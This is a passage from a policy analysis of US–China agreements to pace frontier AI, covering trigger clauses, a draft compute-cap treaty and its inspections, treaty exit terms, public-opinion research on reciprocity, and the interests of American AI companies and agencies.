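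Much would depend on the official who certifies the Chinese rule. A president who disliked the waiting period could prevent certification indefinitely, while one who liked it could have a weak rule certified. Congress could reduce both risks by listing what the Chinese rule must contain and setting a deadline for the decision. The law would also need a clause suspending the American rule if China dropped or stopped enforcing its own. Someone would then have to renew the certification regularly, which would require continuing verification.

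Two such laws could also block each other. If the Chinese and American laws each took effect only once the other was in force, neither would ever start. The solution is for each to take effect once the other has passed, even if the other is not yet in force. American states use this kind of trigger in the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. They agree to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once states with a majority of the electors have enacted the compact.

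No country appears to have passed an AI law of this kind. The nearest proposal is in Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which suggests that countries should be allowed to import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their rules on frontier AI. This is easier to defend to legislators who fear restraining their own country, but it would not constrain a country that can make enough chips for itself.

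### What each side would have to reveal

Both a treaty and a trigger clause depend on evidence that the rival is complying, and collecting it means letting foreigners see things that companies and governments would rather hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that gives the most detailed account of what this could involve. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that AI much smarter than people would lead to human extinction. The treaty would go well beyond pacing by stopping the development of more capable general-purpose AI, potentially for decades, while people went on using existing models.

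The United States and China would lead a coalition that they hope nearly every other country would join. At first these two countries alone would sit on its executive council. The council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto decisions by the technical staff. The limits depend on the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
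| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the ban would allow. Scher and colleagues set the limits this low because nobody knows how much computation it takes to make a dangerous model, and because methods improve every year, letting developers do more with the same computation. The second reason is also why the draft would ban some AI research.

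To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. They would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and intelligence agencies, and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. A cluster of exactly that size, running constantly at full speed, would take about two years to reach the banned level but only about a week to reach the level that requires approval, so inspectors could easily miss smaller violations.

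Before a run in the middle range, the developer would have to give the coalition's staff access to all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be in the building and approve the run in writing. They would check the code to make sure it used only methods on an approved list. The staff could demand copies of the model during and after training. To limit leaks, the draft would require logs of who accessed the data and forbid inspectors to take any of it away. Even so, a Chinese official could examine an American company's training code and then stop the company from using it, and an American official could do the same in China.

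### Who would object to the checks

In their 2026 version, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up the American lead, could leak sensitive information, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They say the political will for it does not yet exist, since as of mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the more demanding parts as support grows. They believe that leaders who understood the danger would act. That may be too hopeful, because a leader could understand the danger and still refuse to let a rival's inspectors in.

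Inspections on this scale would create opponents even among people who accept the limit itself. Developers would worry about revealing their training methods, which are among their most valuable secrets, and security officials about revealing military projects in the same data centres. Beijing might suspect that a register of Chinese chips would help Washington enforce its export controls. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse the power to monitor training and track researchers, though they think an uncontrolled race poses a greater risk of authoritarian rule. A legislator who distrusts China may insist on strict inspections and lose the votes of colleagues who would have accepted a limit without them.

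The nuclear treaties offer some evidence of this drawback. SORT contained no inspections and relied on those of an earlier treaty, START I. That treaty had expired by 2010, so New START needed a new inspection system, which gave senators more to examine and criticize. Some opponents accused Obama of compromising on the technology for checking compliance. But Kerry had also criticized SORT because its verification was too weak, and the Senate voted 50–45 to reject his attempt to strengthen it. Senators do not always demand strict checks, at least when they trust the president and relations with the rival are good. Both conditions would be hard to meet in an agreement with China.

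Some proposed checks are less intrusive. Belfield describes one in which an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time is probably busy, but the auditor learns nothing about what it is doing. This could expose an operator who falsely claims that a data centre is idle, but not one who claims to be serving customers while secretly training a model. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse expect resistance to chips that "call home" with details of their work, which their secure processor would not need to do. They also mention zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical way to prove one fact, such as that a model meets an agreed safety standard, without revealing anything else. These proofs still take too much computation for most AI work.

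They also point out that inspections are harder to schedule for AI than for nuclear programs. Nuclear inspectors can time their visits by estimating how long a country would need to make enough uranium for a bomb. Nobody can estimate how long a laboratory needs to reach a dangerous new capability, so visits might have to be very frequent or continuous, which would let inspectors see more of the laboratory's work.

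How much a country has to expose also depends on the measure. Testing before release requires much less exposure than a compute cap, because evaluators can test a finished model without learning how the developer trained it. A waiting period falls in between, because someone has to confirm that the developer is not already using the new model to build its successor.

### How treaties end

Legislators who accept a treaty's limits and checks may still want to know how their country could leave. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed major weapons and environmental treaties and found none that specified when its purpose would be achieved and its limits could end. The treaties mostly set out how a dissatisfied member may leave.

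| Treaty | Planned duration | Notice for leaving | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least 14 years | Two years, no reason needed | Japan gave notice, which ended it for everyone |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, plus up to five | Three months | Expired in 2026 |
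| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Unlimited | One year, after the first three | Still in force, but the United States has left twice |

The nuclear treaties allow a country to leave only if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. In practice each country judges this for itself, though others may disagree. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many members still do not recognize its withdrawal.

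Finke assumes an agreement among China and the NATO countries to cap training compute, and proposes that it last five years. During that time a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap. These would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the cap for another two years or let it end.

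The conditions come later because nobody can yet say how much safety research is enough, and a few years under the cap would provide better evidence. A fixed term has a clear end. But without conditions, developers who expected the cap to lapse could spend the last months preparing for much larger training runs, and companies and other interested parties would know exactly when to press governments. Postponing the conditions makes the agreement easier to sign but leaves a difficult negotiation for the fifth year, when each government can still refuse.

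Members could also leave early, for extraordinary reasons, with four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on the risk that a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the level of the cap and starts to build a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members who gave notice as soon as building began would be out of the agreement by the time it finished. Only about a quarter of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods. Finke would not include a right to withdraw if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI.

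This reasoning applies better to a newcomer than to a member that leaves. The United States and China already have the chips and the buildings. If one gave notice, it could spend the four months collecting data and planning a training run, then start the run as soon as it was free. The other would at least have the same four months to prepare, provided it noticed no cheating before then.

### The end of the INF Treaty and New START

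In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, which Russia denied. The Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and left that August. It also complained that China, which was not a party, had built large numbers of the missiles the United States had given up, a problem that even full Russian compliance would not have solved.

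New START declined more slowly. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The two governments extended the treaty in 2021 for the five years it allowed. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying that Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies were seeking its defeat in Ukraine. As the treaty neared expiry, he offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

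Trump turned him down. Mint's *Trump calls for new pact as New START nuclear treaty expires* reports that he called New START "badly negotiated", said it "is being grossly violated", and asked for a modernized treaty instead. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, insisted that a new agreement include China. China answered that its nuclear forces were not on the same scale as those of the United States and Russia, and that it would not take part at this stage. It had at least 600 warheads, far fewer than either country, but had been adding about 100 a year.

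In this case Russia offered to match American restraint, and Washington still refused. A sincere worry about cheating could explain the refusal, since nobody could inspect Russian sites any more. But Washington also demanded Chinese participation, which no promise from Putin could have secured.

On November 19, 2026, in Shenzhen, Trump, Putin and Xi discussed nuclear weapons as a group for the first time and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this "useful but woefully insufficient". The association, which campaigns for disarmament, notes that the three countries have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010, without tangible results. No negotiations on new limits are under way. The modernization that Obama promised to get New START approved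 has continued after the treaty ended.

An agreement on frontier AI between the United States and China could fail in the same way if a third country caught up with them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up, less than half the five-year term Finke proposes. The two governments would therefore need a plan for other countries from the start, or their own hawks would likely cite those countries as a reason to leave.

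### Does an easy exit win votes?

A treaty is probably easier to approve when it is easy to reverse. The Bush administration defended the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) partly by arguing that it did not require either country to destroy its weapons, so the United States could reassemble its missiles if circumstances changed. That appealed to hawks, and doves preferred a modest treaty to none.

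An easy exit also makes it easier for the rival to leave. The worried legislator from the earlier example gains 3 points if both countries keep the agreement and loses 4 if China breaks it. Suppose that a short notice period helps her as much as early detection did, so that she loses only 2. If she puts the risk of a Chinese breach at 30 percent, the agreement is worth 0.9 points to her without the exit clause. With the clause, it is worth more than that as long as the risk stays below 42 percent, so she should want the easier exit unless she expects it to raise the risk that far.

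A government that expects the cap to end soon has less reason to close data centres, discourage investment in larger ones or move researchers to other work. A short agreement might pass comfortably but delay dangerous models by only a few months. A longer commitment would do more for safety if both countries kept it, but fewer legislators would risk voting for it.

A treaty's text only partly determines how quickly a country could resume training. Scher and colleagues note that if countries dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, anyone who broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their plan instead keeps the chips running under supervision, partly so that governments might accept it. A country could therefore resume training very quickly, whatever notice it had promised to give. A two-year notice period would mainly hold back governments that obeyed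 it, so a legislator who distrusts Beijing has good reason to prefer four months' notice.

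## Whether voters care what other countries do

A legislator who refuses to act before China does may be following her own judgment or her constituents'. If her constituents are holding her back, a Chinese promise to limit AI should make American limits more popular and leave her free to vote for them. Political scientists have tested this idea repeatedly on climate policy, usually by telling people what other countries are doing and asking what their own country should do. Nobody appears to have tested it on frontier AI. Pollsters have instead asked Americans whether they would accept limits that might cause the US to lose its lead over China.

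### Acting alone on climate

Most people say their country should act on climate change whatever others do. In a 2009 German Marshall Fund survey, 76 percent of Americans thought the United States should do as much as it could even if others did less, while the other 24 percent thought it should do only as much as other countries did. *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz 2013) compares this with a World Bank poll of 16 countries. On average, 86 percent of respondents wanted their country to act whether or not the Copenhagen climate talks produced an agreement, and 8 percent wanted it to act only if others did. In China the figures were 96 and 2 percent, though people there may be careful about what they tell a pollster.

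In the Byrd-Hagel resolution, the Senate insisted on commitments from developing countries, but few ordinary Americans shared that position. In nine surveys that Tingley and Tomz collected from 2002 to 2013, an average of just 9 percent wanted to cut emissions only if industrial and developing countries both did so, while 80 percent wanted to cut them regardless.

Survey respondents can give such an answer without having to pay for the policy. Tingley and Tomz found that people who expected climate action to raise energy prices were just as willing to act alone as people who did not, but that willingness might fall once people had to pay the higher bills.

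A survey asked 708 American adults what the United States should do in five situations, ranging from a large increase in other countries' use of fossil fuels to a large cut. Scores ran from −100, for a large American increase, to 100, for a large American cut. The average was 53 if other countries changed nothing, 64 if they made a small cut and above 70 if they made a large one. It did not fall if other countries used more fossil fuels. Fifty-five percent of respondents gave the same answer in every situation, 23 percent consistently followed other countries, and 5 percent consistently did the opposite, often to make up for pollution abroad.

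On average, the Americans Tingley and Tomz surveyed would match other countries' restraint but would not respond to foreign pollution by polluting more. Intrinsic reciprocity requires both responses, because the threat of retaliation is supposed to deter cheating. The survey found much more support for extrinsic reciprocity, such as imposing economic sanctions on polluters or criticizing them in international forums, especially if the polluter was breaking a treaty. An AI agreement might therefore be easier to defend to voters if the United States answered Chinese cheating with trade restrictions and kept its own safety rules. However, voters might be less willing to keep a compute cap than an emissions limit when others cheat, since a country that kept its cap alone could fall behind militarily.

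Tingley and Tomz recruited their sample through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. The sample was not typical of the country, since 53 percent were Democrats and 25 percent Republicans. Republicans were somewhat more likely than Democrats to follow other countries (28 percent versus 21 percent), but the sample had only 176 Republicans, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

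### When other countries share the cost

One experiment tested something close to the American argument about China. Tvinnereim, Lachapelle and Borick (2016), in *Is Support for International Climate Action Conditional on Perceptions of Reciprocity?*, asked people in the United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden whether their country should commit to cutting emissions. Some respondents first read that China might or might not cooperate, while others read nothing about China. Reciprocity mattered to the Norwegians and Swedes but not to the Americans and Canadians. The researchers attribute this difference to country size, perhaps because people in a small country know how little its own cuts can achieve.

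Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2022), in *Domestic provision of global public goods*, did find that people in China and the United States, the two largest emitters, became more supportive of further action at home when they learned that other countries were reducing their emissions. News that others were increasing emissions did not reliably reduce support. Reactions also depended on which other country was involved and on what people's own country had done in the past. This resembles the lopsided pattern in Tingley and Tomz's data, and suggests that a Chinese promise could gain more support for a limit on frontier AI than a Chinese refusal would lose.

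In *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022) measured how much support for a carbon tax rises when other countries commit to it too. They surveyed 6,000 adults in France, Germany and the United Kingdom in April 2019. Approval was 53 percent when the question described the respondent's own country acting alone, and 59 percent when it said that other major economies had decided on the same tax. The difference is modest, but it turned a statistical tie into a clear majority.

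The gain almost disappeared among people who read that most experts expected the tax to prevent only a few of the harms of climate change. Other countries' participation evidently does not make a weak policy attractive, so a Chinese promise to run superficial tests might do little to increase public support for an American testing law. But effectiveness cannot be the whole explanation, because even among people who read that the tax would prevent most of the harm, approval rose from 57 to 62 percent when other economies joined. Fairness may explain some of this increase, since respondents also thought that joint action would spread the costs more fairly.

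In another experiment, Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout asked respondents, including Americans, to choose between pairs of climate plans that set household costs at home and abroad. According to the 2021 draft of their paper, a very high cost at home, about $267 a month in the United States, made people 25 percentage points less likely to choose a plan if other countries paid very little, and 21 points less likely if others paid a great deal. High costs abroad thus offset about a sixth of the effect of high costs at home. People also gave extra support to plans in which the two costs were exactly equal, which favours identical duties over merely equivalent ones in an AI agreement.

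An earlier experiment makes it doubtful that people want partners mainly to avoid paying for free-riders. In 2013, Bechtel and Scheve asked adults in the same four countries to compare hypothetical climate agreements. Some preferred agreements with more members, but Tingley and Tomz reanalysed the answers and found that this preference was no stronger for expensive agreements than for cheap ones. If respondents had feared free-riders, they should have cared more about who else was paying as their own costs rose.

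The most recent evidence for reciprocity is correlational. *They reduce, we reduce* (Tam, Ohnuma and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 4,000 people in China, India, Japan and the United States. Those who thought other countries were making an effort on climate were more supportive of climate policies at home. The link was weaker among people who felt a personal obligation to act, as one would expect if their support did not depend on what others do. But the study did not randomly assign these beliefs, and people who care about the climate may simply be more hopeful about other countries.

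### Offers with conditions attached

In most of these studies, other countries had already acted or were acting. A government that wants to move second can only offer to act if others do. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, tested how the public responds to such offers. They ran three experiments in October 2021, the week before the Glasgow climate summit, with at least 1,000 people in each of ten countries, including the United States, China, India, Germany and Brazil.

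In the experiment closest to the AI debate, researchers first asked respondents how far their own country should promise to cut emissions by 2030. They told respondents that, according to scientists, countries needed to cut by 30 percent on average. After some unrelated questions, respondents read about another country's pledge and answered the first question again. The researchers adjusted the pledge to each person's first answer. For example, someone who had said 40 percent would read one of the five pledges below.

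| Pledge by the other country | Cut that respondents then wanted at home |
|---|---|
| 30 percent, whatever others do | Lower |
| 30 percent, plus 10 if others agree to the same | Lower |
| 40 percent, whatever others do | Baseline for comparison |
| 40 percent, plus 10 if others agree to the same | No increase |
| 50 percent, whatever others do | Slightly higher |

Another country's offer to go from 40 to 50 percent if others did the same had no more effect on the public than a plain promise of 40 percent. Only an unconditional promise of 50 percent moved the public, and only slightly. Whether respondents thought the other country was similar to their own made no consistent difference. Unlike Tingley and Tomz's respondents, these respondents also wanted less from their own country if the other one promised less than they did.

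In another of the three experiments, respondents chose which of two developing countries should have priority for money and technology. A country that made the last part of its promised cut depend on this help usually lost support compared with one that promised the same total outright. A condition increased support only if the country also promised a great deal unconditionally, which few such countries do. Aklin and colleagues suggest that people may take a condition as a sign that a country is not serious. American voters might similarly be slow to support a deal in which China would run tests only if it got, say, easier access to chips.

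Conditions were more popular in the remaining experiment, where people chose between pledges their own government could make. They preferred an unconditional pledge for modest cuts, but support for ambitious cuts was about 5 percentage points higher if the last tenth depended on other countries doing the same. People would thus accept the cuts they believed were necessary without waiting for other countries, but wanted other countries to match any further cuts.

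This is awkward for a government that plans to move second. Suppose the United States says it will impose a 60-day waiting period if China does, and China says the same about the United States. Each offer might please the public at home, but neither would make people in the other country keener to accept. Likewise, a trigger clause could help a bill through Congress, but it would not by itself create demand for a matching law in China.

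The results support a mixed pledge. The United States could require testing before release whatever China did, and offer to adopt a waiting period or compute cap if China did the same. Requiring testing first would give up little of the US lead, and the condition would apply to the measures that voters are most likely to want other countries to match. Going first might also move opinion abroad a little, though the effect on Aklin and colleagues' respondents was small and Chinese leaders do not have to win elections.

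Aklin and colleagues tested reactions to pledges, not to a signed agreement that inspectors can check. A limit that both countries have already accepted is more like the carbon tax that other major economies had already decided on, which did win votes. The study's respondents were also internet users, and the public pays little attention to negotiations. Aklin and colleagues allow that officials and interest groups, who follow negotiations more closely, may respond to a conditional offer even if the public does not.

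### What people want from AI rules

The largest experiment on AI rules did not test reciprocity. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents repeatedly chose between two proposed regulations. Each aimed to protect people's safety or strengthen innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. The rules concerned AI in workplaces, policing and war rather than the training of frontier models.

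People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. The American preference for safety was among the strongest, while the Chinese preference was weaker and could have been due to chance. Across all seven countries, respondents slightly preferred international rules to national ones, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. These results don't show that either public is indifferent to what the other country does, because two countries can adopt identical national rules, and an international rule need not include a particular rival.

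People who want safer AI do not always want restraint between armed rivals. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. The survey found that the public did not reject these uses on principle, and that people who saw greater risks in AI were, unexpectedly, more likely to support them. An agreement that exempted military systems might therefore lose few votes, but it would leave the main security worry unresolved.

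American polls consistently show majority support for AI regulation. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a research group that favours safety rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels. It published the results and full question wording in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

| Question | For the safeguard | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
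| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% |
| National-security testing of the most capable models | 59% | 23% |
| International coordination on standards | 55% | 26% |

The question with the most lopsided result offered unbalanced options. The option for standards mentioned preventing AI from making biological weapons or escaping human control, while the option for no regulation left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. Most of the questions concerned testing, review and general standards, against which the competitiveness objection is weakest. A question closer to limits on training was whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Eighty-two percent agreed, but respondents were not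 told how long that might take or whether Chinese companies would wait too. The question on coordination concerned allies.

### Would Americans give up the lead?

Several pollsters have asked voters to choose between AI safety and staying ahead of China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred a rapid one to stay ahead of countries like China. Caution was easy to choose because the question did not mention that being careful would mean falling behind.

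In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the American lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the lead might go to China, and that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. In an earlier survey by the same firm, however, a majority also wanted to maintain the American lead and slow China's progress. These voters want both safety and the lead, but put safety first if they have to choose, so a limit that bound both countries might suit them.

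The Politico Poll of September 2026 found less willingness to risk falling behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead. A poll of 2,051 adults that same month, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that people wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, but most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. The United States could do both only if China slowed down even more.

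The US lead in AI seems less important to Americans when polls ask about it by itself. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 percent of 3,488 adults surveyed in June said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, 34 percent said it was somewhat important, and 22 percent said it was not too important or not at all important. An AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) found that about eight in ten adults considered it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Respondents could call both goals important, so the poll shows which one ranked higher but not what people would give up for either.

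The public also sees the race differently from how officials describe it. In Pew's survey, only 12 percent thought the United States was more advanced than China, while 36 percent thought China was ahead and 33 percent were unsure. American developers are in fact ahead by some months. A politician who warns that regulation would lose the lead is therefore defending a lead that few voters think their country has. Some voters might accept a mutual slowdown more readily because it would keep China from extending what they see as its lead. Others might think that a country already behind should not slow down at all.

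RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that support for American leadership in AI was stronger among people more familiar with AI applications, even after controlling for sex, education and age. If familiarity causes that support, the public could become less willing to accept unilateral limits as AI spreads. But people who already think AI matters may also be more likely to try it.

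### The question that pollsters have not asked

None of these polls varies whether China accepts the same limit, and no published survey seems to do so. A 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute partly addressed the question. Time reported that half of voters wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building very powerful AI, while 23 percent preferred to race China. But the first option had the United States impose the limit without requiring China's agreement. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey that found majorities in both parties for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. The survey did not compare the treaty with a US-only ban.

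The missing experiment would be simple to run. One group would read that the United States is considering a 60-day waiting period. A second group would also read that China has adopted the same wait, and a third would read all of this and that inspectors can confirm China's compliance. The difference in support between the first two groups would measure the effect of China's commitment, and the difference between the last two would measure the effect of verification. Detecting a gain as small as the six points for the carbon tax would require roughly 1,100 people per group. A sample the size of Pew's would be about right, but the AI Policy Institute's whole sample would be too small.

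Results on AI could be quite different from those on climate. Many Americans see climate action as a duty that doesn't depend on what other countries do. If they see a limit on AI more as disarmament, Chinese participation should matter far more. But a testing law that two-thirds of voters already support has less room to gain support from a foreign promise than a carbon tax supported by half. The effect would probably be largest for compute caps and waiting periods, and among Republicans. Fifty-four percent of Republicans told Pew that American leadership was highly important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats.

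### Popular measures that do not pass

The public does not seem to be the obstacle, at least on testing. In the AI Policy Institute survey that began eight days after Trump signed his order on voluntary review, voters preferred required review by almost three to one. Only 40 of 100 members of the hypothetical legislature favoured acting alone, and support among real voters appears to be much higher. A Chinese commitment would therefore have to change the minds of legislators, companies or officials, some of whom oppose limits because of the cost to particular firms and districts.

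Legislators may also see the question differently from voters. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety over innovation less strongly than others did. These people were not politicians, but they resemble politicians more than the average voter does. Legislators may also misjudge what their constituents want. Aklin and colleagues cite research showing that this often happens, including on climate policy. If a legislator wrongly believes that her voters would punish her for slowing AI development, a poll could correct her even if China made no commitment.

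But legislators have reasons to discount the polls. A person can support a testing law without considering it when voting. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 77 percent called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent, but respondents did not have to rank AI against prices or health care. Few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party was better at handling AI, so even a voter who cares about it may not know whom to reward. In the same poll, 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling the issue, but that disapproval had not led him to support mandatory review.

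Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57 percent supported banning local data centres when the alternative was data centres without AI rules, but only 38 percent did when the alternative included safeguards. In a 2024 survey by America's New Majority Project, a political group, 66 percent preferred policies that limit rapid AI development, but support softened when the question mentioned that China might lead. The role of age is also unclear, since older voters were more worried than younger ones in the AI Policy Institute's survey, while people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60 in the AP-NORC poll.

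A poll's sponsor can influence the result through the wording of the questions. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, which represents musicians, actors and writers whose work AI threatens. The poll found that safeguards and copyright protection were more popular than leading China in technology. Other polls agree, but an industry group could probably find less support for the same safeguards by describing them as a gift to Beijing.

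In a real campaign over a compute cap, opponents would describe it in exactly that way, and the Politico result suggests they could turn a comfortable majority into an even split. A verified Chinese commitment would make that argument harder to use, so it may affect public opinion mainly by protecting the support a limit already has. That could matter most to Republican senators, whose voters care most about the lead and whose votes a treaty would need.

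## Who gains and who loses inside the United States

A senator deciding how to vote on an AI treaty would hear from companies, federal agencies and campaign donors far more often than from ordinary voters. As in the made-up legislature, a matching commitment from China would reassure those who fear China, but it would not win over those the treaty would burden anyway or those who want to keep the American lead.

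Few of these groups have stated a position on a limit that would also bind China, so the positions in the table are estimates based on their interests.

| Group | Training limit on American companies only | Same limit in China too | Testing before release | Main reason to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading closed-model developers | Lose ground to Chinese models | Keep ahead of China for longer, but grow more slowly | Affordable | Fear of the rival |
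| Open-weight developers | Catch up with leaders held at the limit | The same, with less Chinese competition | Expensive | Cost |
| Chip makers and cloud companies | Lose sales | Lose at least as many sales | Little effect | Cost |
| Investors | Lose on most AI shares | Probably lose less | Worse for start-ups than for large companies | Cost |
| Defence and intelligence agencies | Lose military advantage | Lose less, but may have to admit inspectors | Learn early what models can do | Rival and lead |
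| Members of Congress worried about China | See the lead shrink | Depends on whether they would accept parity | Little to fear | Rival and lead |
| Labour and opponents of data centres | Gain time, perhaps fewer data centres | The same | Little effect | None |
| Safety organisations | Gain some safety | Gain more | Gain some | None |
| Future users and patients | Wait longer | Wait longer | Wait slightly longer | Cost |

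### The leading developers

Anthropic has used the competitiveness objection to explain its own conduct. In 2023 it promised to pause development if its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to keep them safe, but it dropped the promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026). Before selling shares to the public that autumn, the company warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. More than 80 percent of the previous quarter's revenue had come from models less than six months old, so falling behind would soon hurt sales.

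Anthropic's closest competitors are American, so a federal law that bound them all would answer much of Kaplan's objection without any promise from Beijing. It would not remove competition from cheap Chinese open-weight models. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate that open models trail closed ones by about four months, and reports that Moonshot offers its best model at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A 60-to-90-day wait that applied only to American companies and stopped all work on their next models could erase half to three-quarters of that estimated lead. The leading developers therefore have a commercial reason to want China bound as well.

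Leading developers would still lose something under a mutual limit. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the company's prospectus as a plan to have AI models build their own successors, which a waiting period would slow. He also concludes that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but wants the rest of its pacing plan to apply across the industry. A compute cap would hurt the leaders more than a waiting period, because companies behind them could keep catching up until they reached the cap. Leading developers therefore probably prefer testing to waiting periods, and waiting periods to caps, even if China accepts the same rules.

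They also have a reason to care how carefully their rivals work. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious accident with any company's frontier AI could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. An accident at a Chinese company might have the same effect in Washington as one at an American company.

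OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for mandatory testing of the most capable models before release, and does not make this conditional on China's actions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates models, would do the testing. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline, so these terms would place little burden on OpenAI.

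Both companies also want the United States to keep its lead. OpenAI calls for stronger controls on chip exports and describes leadership in compute as a safety strategy. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told senators that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In a paper on the AI race up to 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead. A president who offered China more chips in return for a waiting period might therefore lose the support of companies that had asked for one.

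### Safety or protection from competitors?

Critics accuse the leading developers of regulatory capture, saying they want regulation because it would keep others out. The best-known critic is David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser and now chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), a sympathetic account on a partisan site, traces his accusations to May 2025. In August 2026 he attacked a plan backed by Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a body that would test models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for their licences, and predicted it would let China win.

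The economic case for his suspicion is that many compliance costs are about the same for a large company as for a small one. A hypothetical bill of $50 million a year would be about 0.14% of Anthropic's recent annual revenue of $35 billion, but 10% of revenue for a challenger with $500 million in annual sales. Tech Trenches, a newsletter highly critical of Anthropic, makes the same argument about tests, resident evaluators and waiting periods.

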